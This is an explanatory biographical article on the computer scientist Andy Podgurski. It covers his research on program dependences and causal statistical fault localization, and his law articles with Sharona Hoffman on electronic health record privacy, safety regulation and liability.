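# Andy Podgurski: software engineering researcher and scholar of health data and law

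## Who is Andy Podgurski, and how did their career begin?

Andy Podgurski is a professor of computer and data sciences at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. They work in software engineering, where they study how to find mistakes in programs and judge how reliable, safe and secure those programs are. Much of this work applies statistics to records of what programs do when they run. Podgurski and their spouse, the law professor Sharona Hoffman, have also written articles together on electronic health records, medical data and discrimination by medical AI.

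Andy Podgurski earned a bachelor's degree in physical education from the University of Massachusetts in 1980, then a master's (1985) and a doctorate (1989) in computer science from the same university, according to Case Western Reserve University's faculty profile, *Andy Podgurski, PhD*. They later joined the faculty of Case Western Reserve, where they teach software engineering, computer security and related topics. Their current department, Computer and Data Sciences, dates from December 2019, according to Spaces4Learning's *Case Western Computer Data Sciences Department* (2019). Before that, computer science shared a department with electrical engineering. The university's *faculty and staff directory* lists Podgurski as a professor, without the "emeritus" that marks retired colleagues.

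They have stayed active in the software testing research community. The conference profile *Andy Podgurski* shows them on the steering committee of ICST, an international conference on software testing, in 2020 and 2021, and on the 2023 programme committee of ISSTA, the symposium series where their first well-known paper had appeared 34 years earlier. It also lists DroidMutator, a 2020 tool that plants small artificial mistakes in Android apps so that developers can check whether their tests catch them.

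### Faults, failures and a misleading statistic

The word "bug" can mean either a *fault*, which is a mistake in a program's code, or a *failure*, which is a run in which the program behaves wrongly, usually because it executed a fault. Here is a small program that prices parcels. The shop charges 5 dollars per parcel, plus 1 dollar for each whole kilogram above 20, plus 2 dollars for insurance.

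```
1  read weight, insured
2  fee = 5
3  if weight > 20:
4      fee = fee + 1
5  if insured:
6      fee = fee + 2
7  print fee
```

The fault is at line 4, which adds one dollar regardless of the parcel's weight. It should add `weight - 20`. A run for an uninsured 25-kilogram parcel is a failure because the program prints 6 instead of 10.

A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and checks whether the result is right. Whether it exposes the fault depends on the input. With a 12-kilogram parcel, the program never reaches line 4, so the test passes. With a 21-kilogram parcel, the program does reach line 4, but the correct surcharge happens to be one dollar, so the test still passes. The second case is worse in practice because the faulty code ran with no visible effect.

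An *execution profile* is a record of what happened inside the program during one run, such as which statements ran and how often. For the uninsured 25-kilogram parcel, the profile would show that every line ran once except line 6, which did not run. A developer who has profiles from many runs and knows which runs failed can look for lines whose execution correlates with failure and read those lines first. This is the simplest version of *fault localization*, the search for the code responsible for observed failures.

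It can go wrong, though. Imagine 100 runs, with customers insuring heavy parcels more often than light ones:

| Parcel | Runs | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 20 kg, insured | 40 | 32 |
| Over 20 kg, uninsured | 10 | 8 |
| 20 kg or less, insured | 10 | 0 |
| 20 kg or less, uninsured | 40 | 0 |

Line 6, the insurance line, is correct, but it looks likely to be faulty because 32 of the 50 runs that executed it failed (64%), compared with 8 of the 50 that did not (16%). Among heavy parcels, the failure rate is 80% with or without insurance (those that did not fail weighed 21 kilograms), and no light parcels fail either way. The parcel's weight affects both whether the customer buys insurance and whether the program fails, and this alone produces the association between insurance and failure.

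Statisticians call this *confounding*, a misleading association between two things that arises because a third affects both. In this small example, the developer would still find the fault, since runs that execute the faulty line 4 fail 80% of the time and line 4 still ranks first. But a program of a hundred thousand lines may have many correct lines like line 6, and some of them can rank above the faulty line if it often runs without causing a failure, as it does at 21 kilograms. Podgurski later worked on ways to correct for confounding in fault localization.

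### Which statements can affect which?

Podgurski's early research, with the software engineering researcher Lori Clarke of the University of Massachusetts, examined how to tell from a program's text alone, without running it, which statements could affect which others. This work used no statistics. Podgurski and Clarke (1989) presented it in *The Implications of Program Dependencies for Software Testing, Debugging, and Maintenance*, a paper at a symposium on testing, analysis and verification. A journal article, *A Formal Model of Program Dependences*, followed in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 1990.

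A *program dependence* is a relation between two statements in which one can affect how the other executes. There are two basic kinds. A statement is *data dependent* on another if it may use a value the other stored, before anything overwrites it. In the parcel program, line 7 prints `fee`, so it is data dependent on lines 2, 4 and 6, each of which may have been the last to set it. A statement is *control dependent* on a branch if the branch decides whether it runs, as line 3 does for line 4. Dependences form chains. Line 7 depends on line 4 for its data, line 4 depends on line 3 for its control, and line 3 depends on line 1 for the weight.

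A tool can find all of these dependences by inspecting the code. By the late 1980s, researchers had proposed using them to choose tests, find faults and predict the side effects of a change, mostly on informal grounds. They lacked a proof that a dependence in the code had the right connection to what happens when the program runs.

Podgurski and Clarke therefore distinguished *semantic dependence*, which people care about, from *syntactic dependence*, which tools can compute. One statement is semantically dependent on another if changing what the second computes can, for some input, change whether the first runs, how many times it runs, or with what values. No algorithm can decide this correctly for every program, because that would solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of determining whether any given program will stop. Tools instead use syntactic dependence, a chain of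 data and control dependences in the program's text, as a stand-in that may not always be accurate.

It turns out that there are two sensible versions of syntactic dependence, and loops are what separates them:

```
1  read x
2  while x is not 0:
3      x = x - 2
4  print "done"
```

Suppose the programmer meant to write `x - 1` at line 3. With an input of 6, `x` falls to 4, 2 and 0, and the program still prints "done", so nobody notices the mistake. With an input of 5, `x` falls to 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, and the program never reaches line 4. The fault at line 3 affects whether line 4 runs, so line 4 is semantically dependent on line 3.

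The usual definition of control dependence does not capture this. It uses a *control flow graph*, which has a node for each statement, arrows to whatever may execute next, and a single exit. Statement B *forward dominates* statement A if every path from A to the exit passes through B. B is directly control dependent on a branch if it forward dominates one of the branch's possible next statements but not another. In the example, the `while` at line 2 can lead to line 3 or line 4, and every path from either line to the exit passes through the `print`. So by this definition the loop does not control the `print`. The definition considers only paths that reach the exit, which leaves out runs that loop forever.

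Podgurski and Clarke called this usual relation *strong* control dependence and added a *weak* one that takes endless runs into account. B *strongly forward dominates* A if B forward dominates A and there is some number k such that every path of at least k steps from A passes through B. This means no run from A can continue forever without reaching B. Weak control dependence is defined like strong control dependence, but with strong forward domination in place of ordinary forward domination. The `print` on line 4 trivially strongly forward dominates itself, but it does not strongly forward dominate line 3, because for any k there is a path that goes round the loop more than k times before reaching the `print`. Line 4 is therefore weakly control dependent on line 2. Line 2 uses the `x` that line 3 stores, which completes a chain from the `print` back to the fault.

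(The names are easy to get backwards. Weak dependence is the more inclusive relation, and every strong dependence is also a weak one.)

*Weak syntactic dependence* is then any chain of data dependences and weak control dependences, and *strong syntactic dependence* is any chain of data dependences and strong control dependences. Podgurski and Clarke proved two theorems about them:

- If B is semantically dependent on A, then B is weakly syntactically dependent on A.
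- If, in addition, some finite stretch of execution is enough to demonstrate the effect, then B is strongly syntactically dependent on A.

A wrong price on a receipt demonstrates a failure in finite time, but a missing "done" does not, because someone who has watched the loop run for an hour cannot rule out by watching alone that it will end in the next second.

Neither theorem works in reverse. Suppose the loop instead reads "while `x` is not 0, set `y` to 1" and is followed by `print y`. There is a path in the text from the assignment to the `print`, so the `print` is data dependent on the assignment. But nothing in the loop changes `x`, so a run either skips the loop or never leaves it, and no value assigned to `y` in the loop can reach the `print`.

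### What the theorems mean for tools

The theorems let a debugging tool rule out statements that can't be causing a problem. If the `print` has no syntactic dependence on a statement, the developer can eliminate that statement as a possible cause. *Program slicing*, a technique that Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, uses this reasoning to reduce a program to the statements that might affect a chosen value. The second theorem supports slicing with ordinary, strong dependences when the program produces a wrong value. When the program hangs, however, the same slicer can discard the loop that is hanging. Starting from the `print` in the example above, it would discard lines 2 and 3 and leave the developer with a line that prints "done" and didn't cause the hang. A tool for diagnosing hangs needs weak dependence, which gives the developer more statements to check because every statement after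 a loop that might not end depends on that loop.

The same reasoning applies in the other direction during maintenance. After a programmer changes what one statement computes, only the statements that depend on it can behave differently, so a tester has grounds for not retesting the rest. Again, the tester needs the weak dependence relation to be sure of this, unless they already know that the loops finish.

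The theorems are less encouraging for choosing tests. A set of tests that exercises every dependence in a program may not exercise every way one statement can affect another. Some dependences, like the one on `y`, carry no effect, and no test can exercise them. Even where an effect is possible, a test can run through the chain without revealing it, as the test with the 21-kilogram parcel did.

The definition of semantic dependence is also limited to changes in what a statement computes, and assumes that the control flow graph and the variables each statement reads and writes stay the same. Writing `x - 2` for `x - 1` fits this definition. The parcel fault fits less well, because the correct line 4 reads `weight` and the faulty one does not, although one can get around this by treating both versions as reading it. If the programmer had forgotten the insurance charge altogether, the program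 would contain no statement for anything to depend on. Forgotten code is a common mistake, and a list of dependences helps with it only indirectly.

Venkatesh Ranganath and colleagues later built on the model in *A New Foundation for Control Dependence and Slicing for Modern Program Structures* (2007), which extended weak control dependence to programs with no single exit, such as servers meant to run forever. An endless loop is normal behaviour for those programs, so a definition that considers only paths to the exit is of little use.

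Podgurski and Clarke's dependence relation either holds or does not, so a statement that could change the output once in a million runs counts the same as one that changes it every time. The survey *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) describes a method that looks for faults by estimating how strong each dependence is. Podgurski's own later research also combined dependences with causal statistics, using program structure to help decide which associations between a statement and a failure are confounded.

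## How did Podgurski use statistics to find faults in software?

Anyone can check the parcel program's output by working out the price on paper, but most programs are harder to check. A compiler can translate thousands of files overnight without crashing and still get some of them wrong, and a person has to compare its output with the rules of the language to find out which. Recording a run takes much less work than judging it. Podgurski's early statistical work was about choosing which runs a person should check, and he turned to locating the faulty lines of code later.

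### Choosing which runs to check

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 runs of a program by its users. Of these, 200 (2%) were failures, though nobody knows this yet, and the testers have time to check 100 runs. If they pick at random, they will find about two failures. The standard error of their estimated failure rate is 1.4 percentage points, so they could easily estimate it at 1% or 4%.

*Stratified sampling* means dividing a population into groups and sampling each, so that rare groups are represented. Suppose a tool sorts the runs by their execution profiles into 9,600 ordinary-looking runs and 400 odd-looking ones, and all 200 failures turn out to be among the odd ones. The testers check 50 runs from each group and find no failures in the first and about 25 in the second. They can't report a failure rate of 25%, because they checked far more than a fair share of the odd runs. Instead,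 they weight each group's failure rate by the group's size:

`0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 50% = 2%`

The standard error is now about 0.3 percentage points. Random picking would need more than 2,000 checks to do as well. A useless grouping, with 2% of each group failing, would still give an estimate that is right on average, but the standard error would rise to 1.9 points because half the checks would go to 4% of the runs.

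In *Partition testing, stratified sampling, and cluster analysis*, Podgurski and Yang (1993) had already combined these techniques. In 1999 Podgurski, Yang and three colleagues published a method that used them to estimate a program's reliability, drawing on runs from ordinary operation so that the estimate would describe what users experience. *Cluster analysis* automatically groups items with similar measurements, so nobody has to say in advance what a suspicious run looks like.

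A tester who wants to fix a program needs to find failures more than to know the failure rate. Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001), in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, compared several procedures for finding them. Each procedure combined a measure of similarity between runs with a way of sampling from the resulting clusters. The profiles recorded which functions called which, according to a conference talk by Orso (2005). Sampling from clusters found failures more effectively than simple random sampling. The best strategy was adaptive and used the results of the first checks to decide where to look next. The best similarity measures gave extra weight to unusual features of a profile.

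Further experiments by the group that year suggested why. Failures often had unusual profiles, and they tended to form small clusters or chains in sparsely populated regions of the profile space. The group therefore proposed *failure-pursuit sampling*, in which a tester who finds a failure checks the runs most similar to it, then does the same for each new failure found.

These methods depend on failures showing up in the profile, and not every failure does. In the parcel program, no clustering of statement counts could separate the failing 25-kilogram run from the successful 21-kilogram one, since both execute the same lines. A profile that also recorded variable values could distinguish them, and Podgurski eventually began using such profiles.

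### Sorting failure reports

After software is released, users report failures, and a thousand reports may come from five faults. Developers want to know which reports belong together before they start debugging. Podgurski, Leon and colleagues (2003) combined three techniques to group them. Supervised classification learns from runs with labels such as "failed" and "succeeded", and can identify the parts of a profile that matter for failure. Unsupervised classification, such as clustering, groups the failed runs without labels. A visual display then places similar failures near each other so that a person can judge whether the groups make sense. Developers can use the groups to estimate how common and how serious each fault is, and can diagnose a fault from several examples of the same failure.

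The group tried this on failures of three large programs and concluded that the strategy "can be effective". Its weak point is the assumption that similar runs fail for similar reasons. Two users can hit the same fault while doing very different things, and one run can execute two faults. Later experiments by other researchers, covering more than 4 billion test outputs and profiles, indicated that analysts would have to leave out many runs to get clusters that each represent a single fault.

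Even a perfect grouping leaves the developer with a pile of related reports and no line number.

### Which line is to blame?

Fault localization tools usually give each statement a suspicion score. One well-known score, Ochiai, is the number of failing runs that executed the statement divided by the square root of (all failing runs × all runs that executed the statement). It equals 1 if the statement ran in every failing run and in no successful run.

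Consider another piece of the shop's software:

```
1  if express:
2      fee = fee * 2
3      if gift:
4          print card
```

The doubled fee should never exceed 20 dollars, but line 2 leaves out the cap, so express orders with an original fee above 10 dollars come out wrong. Line 4 is harmless. Suppose 100 runs go as follows:

| Order | Runs | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Express, card printed | 40 | 16 |
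| Express, no card | 10 | 4 |
| Not express | 50 | 0 |

The faulty line 2 has an Ochiai score of 0.63, and the harmless line 4 has a score of 0.57. Line 4 also looks suspicious in a plain comparison of failure rates. Of the 40 runs that executed it, 16 failed (40%), against 4 of the 60 that did not (7%), a difference of 33 points. But line 4 prints a card only on express orders, and only express orders fail. Among express orders, the failure rate is 40% both with a card (16 of 40) and without one (4 of 10), so the difference is zero.

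This is confounding again, and here the program's own structure produces it. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, proposed to remove it by fitting a regression for each statement:

`Y = a + tT + bC + e`

Y is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the statement ran, and C is 1 if the code controlling it ran. The term e covers whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient t estimates the statement's effect on failure and is used as its suspicion score. For line 4, the controlling code is line 3, which runs on every express order. Fitting the equation to the table gives a = 0, b = 0.4 and t = 0. Without the C term, t would be 0.33, the same misleading difference as before.

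The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *back-door criterion* justifies adding C. It uses a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Paths between T and Y that begin with an arrow *into* T carry association that T did not cause. Adjusting for variables that block all of these paths removes the confounding, provided the graph is right. Medical researchers have to argue about what the graph should look like, but Baah and their coauthors could take theirs from the program's dependences, the relation that Podgurski had helped to formalize two decades earlier.

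For lines 2 and 3, the regression gives t = 0.4, since half the runs execute them and 40% of those runs fail. The two lines tie because they always run together, and no method based only on which statements ran can tell them apart. The regression still narrows the developer's search to these two lines, which don't include the card printer.

Baah and colleagues reported that the regression significantly improved fault localization. They tested it on nine standard research programs, including the text editor Sed, and compared it with other scores, including Ochiai and an older one called Tarantula. In the dissertation *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization*, completed two years later, Baah objected that existing scores find the program elements most associated with failure, which may not be the ones that cause it.

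### Repairing the regression

In the original parcel program, the 2010 regression would still have made the harmless insurance line look faulty. The `if insured` check that controls the line executes in every run, so C is always 1, and adjusting for it leaves the line's 48-point difference unchanged.

A follow-up by the same three researchers handled cases like this by also accounting for data dependences. The insurance line adds 2 to `fee`, and line 4 may have been the last line to set `fee`. So the analysis should compare runs that agree on whether line 4 executed. Comparing heavy parcels with heavy parcels and light with light removes the false suspicion.

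The tests can also be inadequate. If every express order included a gift card, lines 3 and 4 would always run together, T would equal C in every run, and no regression could separate their effects. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011), in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, called this a lack of *overlap* and distinguished it from a lack of *balance*, where the runs that execute a statement differ in other ways from those that do not. They addressed poor balance with matching, which compares runs that are alike in what else they executed, and poor overlap by estimating the missing outcomes. Statisticians call the underlying requirement *positivity*, meaning that each kind of run must have some chance of occurring both with and without the statement. Bai, Sun and Podgurski (2015), in *The Importance of Being Positive in Causal Statistical Fault Localization*, revisited how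 the regression behaves when that requirement fails.

### UniVal

The most developed version of this research came in 2021. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, presented a tool named UniVal that examines the values a program computes as well as the branches it takes. It works in four steps:

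1. UniVal rewrites each branch condition as an assignment to a true-or-false variable. The condition `weight > 20`, for instance, becomes a variable that is true for heavy parcels. Conditions and ordinary assignments then get the same treatment.
2. It runs the tests and records each assigned value, along with the values that went into the assignment. For assignments inside loops it keeps only the last value.
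3. For each assignment, it trains a *random forest*, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict failure from the assigned value and the values that went into it.
4. It asks the forest how often the runs would have failed had the assigned value been different, holding the other recorded values fixed. The suspicion score is the largest difference in predicted failure rate between any two values it tries. For numbers, it tries ten values spread across the recorded range.

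No one has to rerun the program with altered values, which some rival techniques require.

One worked example is a real fault in Google's Closure Compiler, where a programmer wrote `<` instead of `<=` in code that marks the position of an error. Only 2 of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other items and ranked it 17th. UniVal ranked it 5th overall and first among the conditions. The researchers then removed the faulty condition from the adjustment for a correct loop condition that depends on it, and the correct condition rose above the faulty one. This is some evidence that the adjustment matters, but the faulty condition's own score also fell, from 0.086 to 0.005, which is puzzling because UniVal trains a separate model for each assignment.

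The main evaluation used Defects4J, a public collection of real faults in 17 Java programs. The researchers excluded some faulty versions, mainly because they had too few relevant tests, which left 800. They measured the share of statements a developer working down the list would read before reaching the fault, and the number of versions in which the fault appeared in the top ten.

| Method | Average share of statements read | Fault in top ten (of 800) |
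| --- | --- | --- |
| UniVal | 10% | 675 |
| 2010 regression, improved | 16% | 606 |
| Ochiai | 17% | 518 |

The "improved" regression also adjusts for the variables used at each statement. Küçük and colleagues added this adjustment to give the older method a better chance. UniVal did worse than a competitor in only 7 of 119 program-by-program comparisons. It took 56 seconds on average, compared with 4 for Ochiai.

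These figures are better than they would be in everyday debugging. To save time, the researchers recorded values only in the classes (the units into which Java code is divided) that contained the fault. A developer with a new bug report does not know which class that is, and finding it may be most of the work. The comparison also covered only numeric assignments and conditions, so it did not test how UniVal handles text. The researchers acknowledged that developers do not read down a ranked list without regard for the surrounding code.

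UniVal would also miss the faulty line 4 in the parcel program, because that line always sets `fee` to 6 and UniVal skips assignments that always produce the same value. At best it would direct the developer to the condition on line 3, which is correct but next to the fault.

### What the causal reading assumes

A UniVal score, like t, measures a causal effect only if the graph includes every important common cause of the statement's behaviour and the failure. Program analysis supplies much of the graph, but it can miss influences from outside the code, such as a slow network. Positivity must also hold, and one run must not change the outcome of another, as can easily happen when runs share a database.

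Positivity is a particular problem for UniVal. The value of `weight > 20` depends entirely on `weight`, and UniVal holds `weight` fixed while it changes the condition. But no recorded run has a 25-kilogram parcel that the program treated as light, so the forest has to extrapolate from other parcels, and the data cannot be used to check whether it does so correctly. The same problem arises wherever the recorded inputs fully determine the result, which is common in ordinary code. The benchmark suggests that UniVal's rankings are still useful, but its scores are hard to interpret literally as causal effects.

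Code can also cause a failure without being faulty. If the program mistakenly sent a 12-kilogram parcel through the branch for heavy parcels, the price would be wrong even if that branch contained no mistake. Since correct code can have a large effect on failure, a high score is at most a reason to inspect the code.

Feyzi and Parsa (2017), in *Inforence*, raised a different objection, that these methods consider one statement at a time, while many failures need several statements to act together. Their example is a small calculator that computes the larger of two numbers incorrectly at one line, but returns that number only if the user asks for it at another. Six of the 12 tests fail, and all six execute both lines. A harmless division elsewhere runs in all 6 failures and only 2 successes, while each of the two lines runs in all 6 failures and 3 successes. Ochiai therefore ranks the division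 first. The 2010 regression does too, giving the division an effect of 0.75 and the other two lines 0.67, because the code that controls all three lines runs in every test. Feyzi and Parsa proposed selecting groups of interdependent statements first and then estimating their combined effect, which ranks the faulty line first in this example. They also complained that the causal methods scale poorly to large programs.

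### Reception

The 2010 paper started a small line of research, much of it by Podgurski's own group. In the survey *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*, Julien Siebert found 25 papers from 2010 to 2022 that applied Pearl's framework to software engineering, 16 of them on fault localization. Podgurski and coauthors wrote 10 of the 16, and 14 directly extended the work with Baah and Harrold. The survey included only papers that used Pearl's framework, so these numbers are a poor measure of the idea's influence on fault localization as a whole.

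Other groups did adopt it. Gore and Reynolds (2012), in *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics*, applied it to conditions in programs and also tried to correct a second kind of bias. Chadbourne and Eisty (2023), in *Applications of Causality and Causal Inference in Software Engineering*, used a looser definition of causal reasoning and found 45 papers. Fault localization was again the largest topic in testing.

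Eleven of the fault localization papers in Siebert's survey used evaluations similar enough to compare, and all eleven reported that causal methods beat the older scores on average. However, nearly every paper in the survey reported an improvement on its own benchmark, and Siebert raised the possibility of publication bias. Many of the early comparisons also used programs with artificial faults. When other researchers later tested seven localization methods on 323 real faults, the ranking matched none of the earlier results from artificial faults. UniVal's results are stronger evidence because it was tested on real faults.

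Statistical fault localization did not become a routine part of programming. Küçük and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no such technique located faults precisely and consistently enough to justify widespread use in industry. By 2025 and 2026, much of the research had turned to large language models that read a bug report, search the code, run tests and propose a repair, with fault localization as one step. These systems can start from a single bug report, whereas Podgurski's methods need many recorded runs, both failed and successful.

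## Why did a software engineer begin writing about health records and law?

Podgurski had studied software faults since the 1980s, and the same kinds of faults in hospital software can hurt people. An *electronic health record* (EHR) is a patient's medical record kept in software, which may also handle drug orders and issue alerts. A fault in that software can cause a patient to receive the wrong dose. Software engineers know ways to look for such faults, but the law determines whether anyone must look, whether the vendor must warn other hospitals, and who compensates the patient.

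Podgurski's spouse and co-author, Sharona Hoffman, is a professor of law and bioethics at Case Western Reserve, with a law degree from Harvard and a master's in health law from the University of Houston. A draft of their first joint article was circulating by August 2006. In their 2010 interviews about their work, neither said whose idea it was to collaborate.

### Keeping records private

The first article, *In Sickness, Health, and Cyberspace* (Hoffman and Podgurski, 2007), was about security and collected cases of medical information reaching the wrong people. In 2002 a veterans' hospital in Indianapolis sold or gave away 139 computers without wiping the hard drives, which held the names of patients with AIDS and mental illnesses. In another case, a banker who served on a state health commission obtained a list of cancer patients and called in their loans.

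The main federal protection was the Security Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Hoffman and Podgurski had four objections to it:

- It bound health insurers, claims clearinghouses and most health care providers, but not an employer, lender or marketing firm that obtained the same records.
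- Patients could see and copy their records, but had no right to learn where the information came from or how anyone had used it.
- Many requirements were vague or optional. Encryption, for example, was only "addressable", so a hospital could skip it by documenting why it was not reasonable and appropriate.
- Patients could not sue under the rule, and civil fines stopped at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement.

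They therefore proposed that the rule cover anyone who knowingly stores or transmits identifiable health information electronically for a business purpose related to its content. They also proposed that patients be able to trace their information and to sue, and that organizations get more detailed instructions.

Companies had already told HHS that detailed instructions would soon be obsolete and might deter technical progress. Hoffman and Podgurski acknowledged that it is difficult to write fixed rules for changing technology. In a companion article, *Securing the HIPAA Security Rule* (2007), they proposed a "best practices" standard. Such a standard can keep up with technology without new regulations, although organizations may argue about what the best practice is.

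In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress made some of the changes Hoffman and Podgurski wanted. The act widened HIPAA's privacy and security provisions, as the oncology news site OncLive reported. It also raised the fines, but it did not give patients a right to sue. Many companies still got access to records by providing services to hospitals and insurers. The Center for Economic and Policy Research counted hundreds of them in *Financialization Through Health IT, Part 1*, often with no strong need for the information. In January 2025, 18 years after Hoffman and Podgurski's criticism, HHS proposed to abolish the "addressable" category and require encryption with few exceptions.

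### Is the software itself safe?

Their next major article was about harm from software that works badly, even if nobody steals data. Hoffman and Podgurski (2008), in *Finding a Cure*, argued that EHR systems needed oversight like that of life-critical medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Only 11% of hospitals had fully installed an EHR system by then, and President George W. Bush had set a goal of computerizing most Americans' records by 2014, so most purchases were still to come.

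They wanted those purchases to go ahead. They described an emergency doctor in Texas who treated a paraplegic patient's infection without access to records held elsewhere. The doctor didn't know that the infection was resistant to the antibiotics, and the patient died of heart failure in the hospital. But computers could also cause mistakes. At another hospital, a pharmacy program produced incorrect medication lists, and patients in many wards received the wrong drugs.

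Under their proposal, health care providers would have to use approved systems, and the government would help pay for them. A regulator would approve each product before sale and monitor it afterwards, and local committees would monitor the systems in their own institutions.

Doing both makes sense in software engineering terms because no set of tests before sale can cover every combination of patient, drug and user. A faulty program can pass its tests, as the parcel program did with a 21-kilogram parcel. Hospitals also configure the software after they buy it, so the version in use may differ from the one a regulator approved.

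The article also called for audit trails, which record who did what, and for *capture/replay*, which lets engineers record a session and reproduce it after something goes wrong. Podgurski's own debugging methods likewise depend on recordings of failed runs.

In HIStalk's *An HIT Moment with … Sharona Hoffman* (2010), an interview to which Podgurski contributed, Hoffman pointed out that neither vendors nor users had to report EHR problems to any regulator. A hospital choosing between two products therefore could not find out which had endangered more patients. Some vendors' contracts prohibited customers from disclosing flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Rush to Electronic Health Records Could Increase Liability Risk* (2010).

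### Replies from the industry

One reader of the HIStalk interview favored specialized products with appropriate certification. A private commission was already certifying EHR products, but Hoffman and Podgurski thought certification was not enough for software that patients' lives depended on. They observed that no responsible doctor would implant a pacemaker without FDA approval.

A later case supports them. Fry and Schulte (2019), in *Death by a Thousand Clicks*, described a patient whose doctor had ordered a head scan through software from eClinicalWorks, a leading vendor. The government alleged that the software never transmitted the order. The scan would in theory have revealed the bleeding in the patient's brain. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had passed a certification test by programming only the drug codes the test used. eClinicalWorks paid $155 million in 2017 to settle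 the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing. If the allegation about the drug codes is right, the product passed because the vendor knew the test in advance, and passing was little evidence of how it would handle other prescriptions.

Other readers of the interview objected that regulation would stifle innovation. One argued that it would keep start-ups out and protect established vendors, who would play a prominent part in writing the rules. Another asked whether vendors would delay security updates to avoid seeking approval again, and who would pay to get free, community-written software approved. A reader who disagreed asked twice which innovations of the previous ten years regulation would have stifled, and nobody in the discussion named one.

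The question about updates is the hardest of these for Hoffman and Podgurski, because approval before sale suits a pacemaker better than a program that changes every month. But this objection hardly applies to mandatory reporting of adverse events, which need not delay an update.

People also disagreed about the size of the problem. By February 2010 the FDA had received 260 reports of malfunctioning health information systems in about two years. The Health Care Blog's *Do EHRs Kill People?* (2010) found that much of the reported harm involved other equipment, such as systems for storing medical images. The writer could connect only 17 of 43 reported injuries directly to EHR software, and concluded that evidence of massive harm was lacking, though he or she conceded that some deaths might have gone unreported. This is a fair reading of the reports, but because reporting was not required, the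 count would have been low whether harm was rare or common.

According to the privacy organization EPIC (2011), a 2011 study by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended a new agency to investigate EHR safety and an end to "hold harmless" clauses, which protect vendors from liability. Some experts wanted the FDA to regulate the systems instead.

### Who is liable when something goes wrong?

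An injured patient can sue a doctor who had no part in designing the electronic health record (EHR) software. Hoffman and Podgurski (2009) examined this risk in *E-Health Hazards*. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. An EHR system can change what reasonable care requires. A doctor who can search ten years of notes may have to explain missing one, and a doctor who overrides a drug warning may leave an electronic record of it.

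The article identified seven likely sources of liability, which the law review blog post MTLR's *Regulating Electronic Health Care Records* lists as follows:

- too little time and too much information
- reliance on other people's diagnoses and treatment decisions
- mistakes in entering data
- problems with decision support, such as automated warnings
- the need to respond to electronic messages
- patients' access to their own health records
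- product defects

Most of these can cause an injury even if the code has no faults. Podgurski told Insurance Journal that a system's poor usability could lead users to make dangerous mistakes "whether or not there is a software bug". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Webinar Panel Urges More Testing, New Center to Improve Safety* (2016) gives an example in which a doctor does not realize that the software prescribes in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the doctor enters 50, meaning 50 milligrams, for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the software will work as designed and order 1,000 milligrams.

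In the HIStalk interview, Hoffman said vendors would be primarily responsible for programming errors and setup mistakes. A hospital could be liable if it customized the software badly or failed to arrange proper training. Its liability for a doctor's mistakes would depend on how much control it had over the doctor. Since most lawsuits end without a published decision, nobody knew how many involved EHR systems.

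The interview also covered doctors' complaints about trivial alerts, which may lead them to click past an important one. A reader replied that hospitals had set up most of those alerts themselves. If so, approving the product as sold would not solve the problem, and the local committees proposed in 2008 would matter more.

*E-Health Hazards* again recommended federal regulation, along with a uniform process for writing clinical practice guidelines. Authoritative guidelines would give doctors and courts a clearer idea of what reasonable care requires. Hoffman and Podgurski also suggested using EHR data to find out which practices work best.

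A November 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* was more optimistic about lawsuits. Hayes (2010), in *Medical Malpractice & Electronic Health Records (EHRs)*, quotes its forecast that liability risk might rise during the transition to EHRs, but that the systems could then reduce both injuries and claims. This is compatible with *E-Health Hazards*, since better records can prevent some mistakes while new software causes others. The journal article also warned that widespread adoption might change the legal standard of care in ways that "may not favor providers". A review summarized in PSNet's *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (2022) still included EHR systems among the sources of malpractice liability.

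### What the government did

The government subsidized certified EHR technology through the HITECH Act, which set aside $19.2 billion for hospitals and doctors who showed "meaningful use" of it, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. HHS issued the detailed regulations in 2010. In *Meaningful Use and Certification of Health Information Technology*, Hoffman and Podgurski (2011) objected that the regulations did not properly address safety.

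Hospitals adopted the systems quickly, and by 2021, 96% of general hospitals had a certified one, according to federal figures. Certification evidently did not prevent rapid adoption, but it came with billions of dollars, so the figure is weak evidence of how FDA approval would have affected adoption.

In 2016 Congress settled much of the question of FDA authority. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded ordinary patient-record software from the legal definition of a medical device if health care professionals create or review the records, the software belongs to a certified system, and it does not analyse the records to diagnose or treat disease. The Act also excluded some decision-support software if the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA can reclaim authority over particular software if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

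As Hoffman and Podgurski had wanted, the Act also bars vendors of certified systems from using contracts to stop customers from discussing safety problems, with limited exceptions. But it did not create the general duty to report adverse events that the two had called for.

*Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?*, a chapter in a book on medical device regulation, examines the usual reasons for treating record software differently from medical devices. Commentators have argued that the software only informs doctors' decisions, does not touch patients directly and changes constantly. The chapter responds that all of this is often true of products that do count as devices. It offers a different reason based on the fact that EHR systems are interconnected, so each must work in a way that preserves the integrity of the whole network. This is a reason to doubt that the FDA, which mostly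 assesses individual products, is the right regulator, though not a reason to leave the systems unregulated.

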